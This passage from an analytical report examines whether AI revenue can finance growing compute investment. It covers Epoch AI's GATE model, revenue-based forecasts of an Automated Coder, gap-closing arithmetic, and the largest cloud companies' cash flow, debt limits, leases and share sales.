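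Lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had an estimated $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. If lead times lengthen as investment grows, it would take until about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would give a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI estimates about five years because it assumes that investors wait for the results of one step before they start the next, and that each wait is longer than the last. Much of the delay would disappear if investors approved the next data centre while the last one was still under construction.

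Epoch AI gives several other reasons the slowdown might be smaller or come later. Better benchmarks might let investors predict what a model will earn before its release. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Lead times might also grow by only four months per tenfold increase. The delay applies to a developer's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the developer gave them a larger share.

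The slowdown hasn't appeared in total spending yet. Large technology companies' capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, which suggests investors aren't waiting to see the results of the last increase. The part of the argument about chip factories has held up better. As Cahn noted, TSMC had raised its capex far more slowly than its revenue grew, and a new factory takes years to catch up with demand.

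This argument treats revenue as information that reaches funders late. Spending can slow while funders are still hopeful and pick up again once good results come in. A revenue gap that never closes would have a more lasting effect on spending.

### How many forecasts use required revenue

None of these forecasts calculates the required revenue for the spending it projects. Two of them, Aschenbrenner's essay and Epoch AI's 2025 report on 2030, compare spending with revenue that AI might plausibly earn. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, GATE, both model investment instead of fixing it in advance. But GATE's result, that the world should optimally invest $25 trillion in AI today, seemed dubious even to Epoch AI.

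Forecasters probably left revenue out partly because it hardly mattered when they designed these methods. A large technology company could pay for a $61 million training run without selling any AI. Bain and Gartner calculate the required revenue but don't forecast when AI will reach any milestone. So the people who estimate the revenue gap have mostly worked separately from those who forecast AI milestones.

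### Revenue as a measure of capability

Some forecasters use revenue for a different purpose. If customers pay for what AI can do, sales are a rough measure of how capable it has become. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extended the revenue of frontier developers, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually:

$20 billion × 4.1⁶ ≈ $95 trillion

Six years of such growth would bring revenue to about $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. An AI industry of that size would presumably do most of the world's work. The date depends a lot on the growth rate, moving to 2033 if revenue triples each year and to 2035 if it grows 2.5-fold.

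The forecasters gave this method some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would indicate human-level AI. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested a nearer target, when revenue from AI coding looks set to exceed the combined earnings of all software engineers.

Lifland and colleagues turned the idea into a formal method in August 2026. They wanted to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model requires an estimate of how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) such a system takes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates this from revenue in three steps.

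1. Fit a curve that relates the leading developer's annualized revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points.
2. Guess how much revenue the developer will have when it first builds an Automated Coder.
3. Read off the score that corresponds to this revenue, and convert it to effective compute.

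Suppose the guess is that the Automated Coder will arrive when revenue is ten times today's. On the historical curve, that revenue corresponds to a score 15 points higher. Scores were rising by 15 points a year in August, so the Automated Coder would arrive in a year. The forecasters expect revenue to grow more slowly than tenfold a year. Anthropic's has grown that fast for several years, but they put the current rate at five- to sevenfold. At sixfold a year, revenue would take about 15 months to grow tenfold.

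The forecasters combine the result with two other methods, one based on time horizon and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and give the programmer method the most weight. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three, and the forecasters admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

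### When the two uses conflict

Bain treats AI revenue as a limit on how much compute the industry can afford, while the AI Futures Project treats it as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. The two readings often agree, because high revenue means both better models and more money for compute, but they can also conflict.

If the December trend continues, revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year will pass Bain's original requirement of $2 trillion in 2029 and the later requirement of $6 trillion around the start of 2030, a year before Bain says it is needed. That would close the gap, but the trend depends on better models and enough chips to serve their users, and funders must pay for both before the revenue arrives. The trend will stop if they stop paying, so it is not evidence that they will continue.

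A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update pointed out that several developers with equally good models could drive prices down, so that capability rose while revenue stayed low. The revenue method would then wrongly indicate slow progress, but developers really would lack the money for the next round of compute. Another reader doubted the revenue figures themselves, because many of the sales come from companies' trial projects and from compute deals that suppliers finance. Such revenue shows little about what AI can do and is a poor sign of lasting demand.

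Developers can also raise revenue by moving chips from research to paying customers. Under the revenue method, this would make the forecast date for the Automated Coder earlier, even though the developer would have less compute to build it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its curve leaves out both the share of compute that serves users and the profit margin on that compute. The forecasters try to correct for both when they choose their growth rate.

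In the AI Futures Model, more compute improves AI, and better AI raises revenue, but revenue doesn't affect the compute inputs. If sales fell short, the model could give a later date because AI seemed less capable, but not because developers had run out of money.

The same year's revenue growth can suggest slower AI progress and still reassure lenders. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and that twofold growth or less would be evidence for later ones. But if revenue doubled while capex rose 70%, the ratio of revenue to capex would rise by about 18%, and a lender would be a little more confident of being repaid.

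## Whether AI revenue can finance the next round of compute

AI revenue is far below the level that Bain and Gartner calculate the investment requires, but it is growing faster than spending. Premise 2 of the revenue-gap argument is that revenue still won't catch up before funders lose patience.

People who expect revenue to catch up usually expect a feedback loop. Developers use more compute to train better models, the models can do more of the work that employers now pay people to do, customers pay for that work, and developers spend the revenue on more compute. If each round earns more than it cost, the industry can finance its own growth.

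AI revenue might not grow enough to finance the next round of compute, for several reasons. More compute might improve models only a little, or better models might automate few additional tasks. AI might also do a lot of valuable work while competition keeps prices so low that customers get most of the benefit. Further investment would then benefit the world but might not be profitable for the companies making it.

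### How GATE models the loop

Epoch AI modeled the whole loop in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a world economy with a single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI chips, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital such as factories. Unlike most forecasts, GATE treats investment as endogenous, meaning it derives spending from expected returns.

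The model starts with effective compute, which in GATE covers all AI hardware and not only the part used for training:

effective compute = Q × S

yearly change in Q = i × H − 0.3 × Q

Q is the stock of hardware, measured in operations a year, and S is the efficiency of software, which starts at 1. i is spending on chips at normal prices, and each dollar buys H operations a year, where H starts at 10^18. The planner loses 30% of the hardware every year. Epoch AI took this rate from a supercomputer whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average, so GATE's rate is on the pessimistic side of the dispute about how long chips last.

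Research improves hardware (H) and software (S), but with strongly diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget speeds up improvement by only about 10%. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only with new purchases.

The planner can't expand the stock quickly at normal prices, because chip factories and their suppliers take years to build. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

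total cost of chips = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(a × i × H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1]

By default χ is 4 and a is 2 years. If the planner adds a tenth of the existing stock in a year, chips cost 1.3 times the normal price. They cost 3.75 times the normal price if the planner adds half the stock, and ten times if the planner doubles it. These increases look too severe for recent years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and buyers still got more computing power per dollar than the year before.

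The second part of the model links compute to work. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10% until the largest training run is big enough, then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

C measures the capability of the best model. T is the compute needed to automate every task. Epoch AI sets it at 10^36.5 operations, a figure from Cotra's 2020 report. C₀ is the value of C at which further automation begins, about 10^30.6 with the default settings. Each tenfold increase in C between C₀ and T automates another 15% of tasks.

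The largest initial training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations, but the planner can also make a model more capable by using more inference compute on each problem. Using up to 100,000 times as much inference compute can replace a roughly 300-fold increase in training compute. Further automation therefore begins once training runs are a little over 200 times their initial size.

Inference compute then determines how much work AI does. In GATE, the number of digital workers on a task is the compute available for it divided by the compute needed to do one person's work. The compute needed rises from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. An H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. At the initial level of software, one chip could therefore do the work of about 30 million people on the easiest task, but it would take about 33 chips to replace one person on the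 hardest.

Human and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital, K:

output = A × (labour)^0.65 × K^0.35

labour = (average of n^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of workers, human or digital, on each task, and A is the level of other technology, which stays fixed. The parameter ρ is −0.65, which makes tasks complements, so a shortage of workers on one task limits the value of extra workers on another. Economists call this bottleneck a Baumol effect.

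Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of the tasks people do, and capital stayed the same. Output would rise by 43% if the displaced workers could not change jobs, and by about 80% if they all moved to the remaining tasks. The gain is limited because people would still have to do the other 70% of tasks.

Finally, the planner chooses the path of investment that gives people the most satisfaction from consumption over time:

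maximize the sum over time of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, g is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year. The default for η is 1.45, so an extra dollar is worth 63% less to someone whose consumption has doubled. This gives the planner a reason not to invest everything, because if AI is going to make people rich, an extra dollar is worth more to them today than it will be later.

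### What GATE finds

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, under the model's default settings, the planner should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is almost 50 times the roughly $525 billion that the five hyperscalers are investing in AI infrastructure in 2026.

Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho expect AI to capture much of that value once it can do all the tasks workers do. Leaving aside discounting, an extra $25 trillion of investment would pay for itself if it made $50 trillion a year start arriving six months sooner.

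Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, notes that most of this spending comes before AI creates much value. The model's planner moves money from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres for the returns they will earn much later. The optimal plan therefore includes a revenue gap, so a large gap today doesn't show that companies are investing too much.

But the planner in GATE, unlike a company, can take money for chips from anywhere in the economy and never has to persuade a lender. Total spending on consumption and investment can't exceed the world's output in any year, but AI revenue doesn't have to cover the cost of chips. The model gives funders a reason to wait for revenue, but it can't show whether they will have to wait longer than they are willing to.

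### A planner's returns and a company's

The default settings also give world economic growth of 23% in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of this at around one in a thousand. Benzell entered the most pessimistic settings that the online version allows and still got 10% growth in 2030. The planner invests so much because it expects rapid growth.

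Potlogea and Ho agree that 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. They tried three additions that make the model more cautious:

- Investors are unsure how much AI can automate, with a 50% chance that it never gets past 30% of tasks.
- Displaced workers can't move to other tasks.
- The planner sees only a tenth of the true effect of research spending, because companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries.

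With all three additions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and still passes 30% around full automation. The first and third additions together reduce AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still about 30 times what the hyperscalers are spending now.

Benzell and Fradkin's objection that matters more for the revenue gap is that the planner receives all the gains from automation, while a company receives only what its customers pay. AI companies would have to collect the $6 trillion a year that Bain says they need by 2031, equal to 12% of the world's wages, even if most of the benefit went to customers.

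The research addition is meant to deal with this, but on its own it hardly changes initial investment. One reason may be that it doesn't apply to training runs. The technical paper compares training to research, because a developer pays once for a model and can run any number of copies. Rivals with similar models can push down the price of using it, just as they can copy a discovery. GATE still counts the full value of training compute to society.

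Chips are different because two customers can't use the same chip at the same moment. The economist Ben Golub points out in a review for Epoch AI that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same solution as the planner, except for research spillovers. If that is right, data-centre owners might capture much of the value of scarce compute while developers struggle to recover the cost of training.

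Golub recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model to see how investment changes when private returns differ from the planner's. Companies might invest less than the planner would because they fail to capture all the gains, or more in a market where the winner takes nearly everything. Fradkin guesses that the failure to capture gains has the larger effect. Benzell was more concerned about waste, since five leading developers each train a similar model, whereas the planner trains one. But compute is growing so fast that dividing training compute by five might delay progress by only about a year.

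Golub also doubts that ρ would stay constant. AI that now helps experienced professionals might later replace them, and the results could be sensitive to such changes.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why actual investment is so much lower than the planner's. Investors may fear regulation or special taxes, doubt that robots will soon do physical work, or follow what others do. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho say they don't know the main cause, but they still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

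The GATE model is weak evidence for any particular amount of spending. Epoch AI says in its guide to the model that the outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's forecasts. The model does show that the potential value of automation could justify far more spending than today's, but that doesn't mean AI companies can turn enough of that value into revenue to finance it.

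### Davidson's wake-up

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff has a similar loop but handles investment differently. Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that going from the first to the second takes 10,000 times more effective compute, and the model's median result was that developers do it in three years, according to Open Philanthropy, the funder he wrote the report for.

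Investment at first grows at roughly its existing rate. Once AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending grows faster. The extra money and AI's own work then speed up research on chips and software.

In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson defends faster spending by comparing it with the value AI could create. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while the world was spending only about $120 billion a year on AI hardware and software research.

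Like GATE, this compares spending with AI's value to everyone. But Davidson's model simply assumes that investors will spend more, without having them calculate a return. Davidson has called the missing profit incentive a significant weakness. If AI companies fail to capture the value they create, Davidson wrote, they might be unable to pay for training runs costing much more than, say, $5 billion, even after investors recognize AI's potential, and takeoff would be slower. This scenario is close to the revenue-gap argument, but Davidson didn't simulate it.

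Davidson's post equates 6% of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year of economic value. AI sales are far below that, but AI may already have passed the 6% threshold, because it refers to what AI could do, not what customers pay for. Whether or not it has, investors have already accelerated spending well ahead of sales, and they now depend on those sales growing quickly.

### What developers have earned so far

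According to *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue per gigawatt hardly changed, rising from $10 billion to around $11 billion.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that building and running a gigawatt of capacity, with costs spread over five years, takes $8.5 billion a year without any return on the investment, or about $11.4 billion with the 12% return that Gartner uses. At these costs, OpenAI's entire revenue would roughly cover its compute, leaving nothing for staff or other expenses. Some of its chips are older and probably cheaper, so its actual costs may be lower.

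If revenue per gigawatt stays the same, a company that loses money on its compute will lose proportionally more as it grows. To close the gap, developers have to earn more from each gigawatt. They could sell more valuable work, get more work out of each chip, or use a smaller share of their chips for research.

Better chips help with this, because each new gigawatt holds more computing power. Suppose that when compute grows by a factor g, revenue grows by g^ε. If ε is 1, doubling compute doubles revenue, and if ε is 0.5, it raises revenue by 41%. Spending grows by a factor s and price-performance by p, so revenue keeps up with spending if:

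(s × p)^ε ≥ s

With spending up 70% a year and price-performance up 30%, ε, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, has to be at least 0.67 for revenue to keep pace with spending. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold while its compute grew about fourfold, which gives an ε of 0.9, comfortably above the threshold. However, some of the revenue came from better algorithms, new products and customers just discovering AI, so the effect of compute alone was probably smaller.

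OpenAI's revenue has grown more slowly in 2026, though still fast. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports* puts it at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion two months later. It was about to pass $40 billion in mid-August, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). That is 87% growth in seven and a half months, or about 2.7-fold a year. Growth varies a lot from month to month. OpenAI's president said revenue rose more than 20% in July, a pace that would multiply it ninefold in a year.

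Anthropic has grown faster. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier. But its securities filing shows that quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 47% and that costs grew faster than revenue, largely because of expensive short-term computing contracts. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would still be 4.7 times as large after a year.

Both companies' revenue is therefore growing much faster than hyperscaler capex, which was up 84% in the third quarter. Falling prices could make this harder to sustain. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reports that prices for leading American models had dropped by almost a quarter since mid-July, as cheaper Chinese models gained customers. After a 25% price cut, usage has to rise by a third to keep revenue level. For revenue to triple in a year when prices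 halve, usage has to rise sixfold, and developers need the compute to serve it unless their models come to need less compute per use.

### How long the gap would take to close

If actual revenue and required revenue each grow at a steady rate, the time until they meet is:

years to close = ln(required ÷ actual) ÷ ln(revenue growth ÷ required-revenue growth)

Suppose required revenue is ten times actual revenue. If actual revenue triples each year while required revenue grows 1.7-fold, in line with capex, the gap closes in ln(10) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 1.7), or about four years. If required revenue stays flat, the gap closes in about two years.

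The table shows how many years it would take to close a tenfold gap. The middle column uses 23% growth, the rate assumed for the cloud companies' operating cash flow.

| Yearly growth of revenue | Requirement grows 1.7-fold | Requirement grows 1.23-fold | Requirement stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 2-fold | 14.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.5-fold | Never | 11.6 | 5.7 |

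If spending keeps rising, halving annual revenue growth from 200% (tripling) to 100% (doubling) extends the time needed to close the gap from four years to 14. If the revenue requirement stays flat, the same change adds little more than a year.

The required revenue that some analysts argue about matters less than the growth rates, at least while revenue is growing this fast. If revenue triples each year and the requirement grows 1.7-fold, closing a twentyfold gap takes only 1.2 years longer than closing Bain's tenfold gap.

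A tenfold gap is plausible for late 2026. At Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue per dollar of capex, the five hyperscalers' $525 billion of capex requires $2.1 trillion of revenue a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $110 billion a year. If all other AI products combined earn the same amount, total AI revenue is about $220 billion a year, and the required revenue is almost ten times that.

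If revenue triples each year and the requirement grows 1.7-fold, the two would meet around the end of 2030 at about $18 trillion a year. That is 15% of today's world output and over a third of the world's wages. This is possible if AI automates work as GATE assumes, but the economy would have to be transformed within four years. If revenue only doubles each year, the two would meet at more than 30 times today's world output, so in practice the gap would never close unless spending slowed.

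If spending levels off instead, revenue has to reach only $2.1 trillion, which it would do around the end of 2028 if it kept tripling. Slower spending would slow revenue growth, because developers would have less compute to sell and to train better models with. But the stock of compute would still grow by more than half in each of the first two years of flat spending. A pause in spending growth could therefore close much of the gap, and funders might then be willing to raise spending again.

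However, required revenue would keep rising for a few years after spending levels off. Bain ties required revenue to the current year's capex, but companies have to recover the cost of chips over the chips' whole lives. If spending levels off after growing 70% a year, and chips last five years, the yearly cost to recover still rises 2.2-fold over the next four years, as larger purchases replace the smaller ones from earlier years. If revenue triples each year, a tenfold gap would then take about 2.7 years to close, instead of the 2.1 years it would take if required revenue stayed flat.

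The formula's weakest assumption is steady growth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth rates have both fallen, as usually happens at fast-growing companies. If revenue grows 200% in the first year and the growth rate then falls by 30% each year, to 140%, 98% and 69%, while the requirement still grows 1.7-fold a year, a tenfold gap narrows to about 3.5-fold after three years and then begins to widen. If the requirement stays flat, the gap closes during the third year.

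While the gap is open, funders earn less than the return they wanted. In the four-year case, where they keep raising spending until revenue catches up, the shortfall adds up to 6.6 times the revenue required in the first year. In the two-year case, where they hold spending level, it adds up to 1.3 times that revenue. Funders who keep raising spending therefore get much more compute but accept about five times the shortfall.

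## How much the largest cloud companies can spend from cash and debt

If AI revenue takes years to catch up, or never does, somebody has to cover the shortfall in the meantime. The hyperscalers can cover more of it than anyone else. They own most of the world's AI compute, most of them can borrow cheaply, and they have advertising, retail and software businesses that would make money without AI. But even they have a ceiling:

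maximum capex = operating cash flow + cash reserves + new borrowing + new shares − dividends − buybacks

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares to pay for its data centres. Buybacks are a company's purchases of its own shares, which return money to shareholders much as dividends do.

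### Capex has overtaken cash flow

Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the five hyperscalers' quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moves the date by about a quarter either way.

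Capex overtook operating cash flow at roughly the projected time. From January to September 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion from operations, according to Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026). The result was a $14 billion deficit, compared with a $143.5 billion surplus in the same months of 2025. Capex had never exceeded operating cash flow in records going back to 2011. Both grew faster than Epoch AI's trends. Ehsan's figures imply that capex doubled from a year earlier and operating cash flow rose 29%.

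The companies freed $68 billion by cutting share buybacks 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, while dividends rose slightly to $37 billion. They can't cut that much again, because ending the remaining buybacks would have paid for only about 2% of capex, and ending both buybacks and dividends would have paid for 9%.

### Stronger and weaker companies

The table compares Epoch AI's crossing dates with free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, reported in 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results.

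| Company | When Epoch AI's trends cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Meta went negative a year ahead of its trend. Alphabet, which was already negative in the second quarter, went negative three quarters ahead of its trend. Some of this may be temporary, because during the quarter Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up stocks of its own AI chips to sell to customers. Microsoft's surplus is also partly temporary, because suppliers delivered some data-centre capacity late, which pushed spending into later quarters. Microsoft expects capex to rise from $39 billion to over $50 billion in the next quarter. In October it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first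 in US dollars since 2017.

Free cash flow can fall quickly, as it did at Amazon. It was $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March, according to The Next Web (2026), and −$7.6 billion in the twelve months to June, according to CFO Dive. In the twelve months to September it was −$42.4 billion, Amazon (2026) reported, even though operating cash flow had risen 29% in a year. Amazon still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027.

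Oracle is in the weakest position. Its capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's trends. PPC Land reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects Oracle to have a cash deficit of $42 billion, even after counting customers' advance payments. In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Many funds are not allowed to hold bonds rated below that level, which are known as junk.

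### What analysts expect

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (August 2026) covers the five hyperscalers and SpaceX. S&P expects their capex to exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027. It expects their free operating cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and doesn't project a recovery until 2029. Earlier in the year, S&P had expected the five largest to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*.

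The recovery depends on AI investment earning a return. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that revenue will accelerate in 2028 while capex grows more slowly. The agency has little evidence of its own for this, because the companies don't publish their returns on AI investment. Nangle explains in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) that the agency's analysts have to assume the companies know what they are doing. The forecast therefore can't show what would happen if the investment never earned a return.

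S&P Global Market Intelligence collects forecasts from analysts at banks and brokers. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) put the five hyperscalers' expected capex at $5.3 trillion by 2030 and identified the main risk as the companies switching from cash to debt before returns justify the spending. By December, the forecast for 2026–2030 had risen to $5.8 trillion, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Analysts then expected capex to use up all of the companies' operating cash flow over fiscal years 2026 to 2028. After the October results, they had raised their capex forecasts for those years by $189 billion but their cash-flow forecasts by only $102 billion.

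The resulting debt is still modest relative to the companies' cash flow. Analysts expect the five companies' combined net debt (debt minus cash holdings) to reach $311 billion in fiscal 2027 and fall to $285 billion in 2028. At the rate of the first nine months, their combined operating cash flow is $700 billion to $750 billion a year, more than twice the net debt expected for 2027.

Debt stays low in these forecasts because analysts expect capex to stop growing after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion each year from 2028 to 2030. If capex kept growing 70% a year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030.

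Analysts have been poor at predicting this spending, though. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web. They may expect a plateau only because the companies haven't announced plans that far ahead.

### How fast debt would grow if the trends continued

Suppose capex and operating cash flow both start at 100, close to where they stand now, and capex keeps growing at 70% a year while operating cash flow keeps growing at 23%. The companies borrow to cover the shortfall. The example leaves out interest, dividends and buybacks.

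| Year | Capex | Operating cash flow | Borrowed that year | Borrowed in total | Total as a multiple of yearly cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 170 | 123 | 47 | 47 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 289 | 151 | 138 | 185 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 491 | 186 | 305 | 490 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 835 | 229 | 606 | 1,096 | 4.8 |

If 100 stands for $750 billion, the companies borrow about $350 billion in the first year, $1 trillion in the second and $2.3 trillion in the third. The first amount looks feasible. US hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The DESK. Four such quarters would raise $460 billion, although some of that would replace old debt. Borrowing $2.3 trillion in a year would be much harder.

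How much the companies would need to borrow depends heavily on how fast capex grows. If capex grew 40% a year instead of 70%, total borrowing after three years would be 0.8 times yearly cash flow instead of 2.6 times. If capex grew no faster than cash flow, the companies would not need to borrow, and compute would still nearly double in the first year.

### How much debt rating agencies accept

Rating agencies usually compare a company's debt with its EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). They count leases and some other commitments as debt. EBITDA is usually somewhat higher than operating cash flow, which is measured after interest and tax, so the multiples in the example would be a little lower on the agencies' measure.

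The limits on debt differ widely, because a higher rating allows less debt relative to earnings. Nangle reports that Microsoft can owe only about one year of EBITDA before S&P would consider lowering its AAA rating, the highest possible. Oracle can owe 4.5 times its EBITDA before it loses its BBB− rating. S&P expects Oracle's debt to be around that level in fiscal 2027, even with a planned $20 billion share sale, so Oracle has little or no room to borrow more at its current rating. Amazon is on course to pass the limit for its AA rating by 2027 unless its earnings improve or its capex slows. Alphabet has the most room to borrow.

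The hyperscalers also start with debt. Fortune's *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data-center buildout* cites figures from Moody's, another rating agency, which imply that the five owed about $586 billion in early 2026, or 0.8 times their yearly cash flow. Adding this debt to the example brings the total to about 1.0 times cash flow after one year, 1.7 after two, 3.1 after three and 5.1 after four. The group would go from roughly the limit for Microsoft's AAA rating to beyond the limit for Oracle's BBB− in three years.

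On these trends, the hyperscalers could probably keep raising spending 70% a year until about 2029 before their debt reached junk levels. If lenders accepted debt of three times cash flow instead of 1.7 times, the companies could continue for only one more year, because their debt would be growing so fast by then.

A downgrade doesn't stop a company from borrowing, so ratings are not a strict limit. Lenders charge more as ratings fall, though the difference can be small for a highly rated company. Nangle thinks a cut from AA to high single-A wouldn't be much of a disaster for Amazon. The next cut would be far more serious for Oracle, because it would turn about $117 billion of its bonds into junk and force some funds to sell them.

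A company may also stay well below its limit. Managers who have protected a AAA rating for decades may not want to lose it for an investment that has not yet paid off. But Ma's *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’* (2025) reports that analysts at Bank of America thought the five had more than enough cash flow to support further borrowing. That was in December 2025, when their free cash flow was still positive.

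### If spending levels off

Suppose the five companies' capex follows the path analysts expect, as shown in the Vanguard chart, and their operating cash flow stays at $750 billion a year until 2030 because AI adds nothing. They would have to borrow about $1.6 trillion, or 2.2 times their yearly cash flow, not counting dividends and interest. If their other businesses raised cash flow by 10% a year, they would have to borrow only about $800 billion, or 0.7 times their cash flow in 2030.

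The hyperscalers as a group could therefore keep spending over $1 trillion a year for the rest of the decade, even if the spending earned no return, if their managers and shareholders allowed it. They couldn't keep raising spending by 70% a year for nearly as long. Limits on cash and debt are thus a much bigger problem for forecasts that extend recent growth than for forecasts in which spending levels off.

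But even today's level of spending may be hard to sustain by ordinary commercial standards. S&P expected the five companies to spend 38% of their revenue on capex in 2026, while Bain assumed that cloud providers could sustain about 25%.

### Leases that don't yet count as debt

The companies also rent data centres, and much of that commitment doesn't appear in capex or reported debt. Moody's found that the five had agreed to $969 billion of future lease payments by early 2026. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that hadn't started, so it wasn't yet on their balance sheets. That $662 billion was more than all the debt Moody's already counted.

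Leases let the companies get more compute than their capex suggests. Epoch AI counts only cash payments for equipment and property, so its figure rises little when Microsoft signs a lease on a data centre. But the companies have to pay the rent later, and Moody's counts each lease as debt once it starts. Adding the $662 billion to the example raises debt to 2.3 times yearly cash flow after two years and 3.5 times after three.

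Even this total leaves out some commitments. Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) notes that the reported figures follow accounting rules that require a lot of judgment about the future. According to Jones's *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (2026), Mark Habib, who leads S&P's ratings of digital infrastructure, thinks it is "safe to assume" that there is more debt his agency can't see. Habib still saw no need to change any ratings in October.

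Meta's deal with the investment firm Blue Owl shows why these commitments are hard to count. Meta rents a data centre from a venture with Blue Owl and can later choose not to renew the lease. Meta has guaranteed that the building will be worth at least an agreed amount if it leaves. IFR reports that S&P counted this guarantee as zero debt, because an outside appraiser valued the data centre well above that amount.

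That is reasonable while demand is strong. But if AI revenue fell short across the industry, data centres would lose value just as tenants wanted to leave them. Companies would then have to pay on such guarantees when they had the least cash to spare.

### Selling new shares

A company that has reached its debt limit can still sell shares to raise money that it never has to repay. Alphabet has raised $85 billion this way, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Berkshire Hathaway provided $10 billion of that, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

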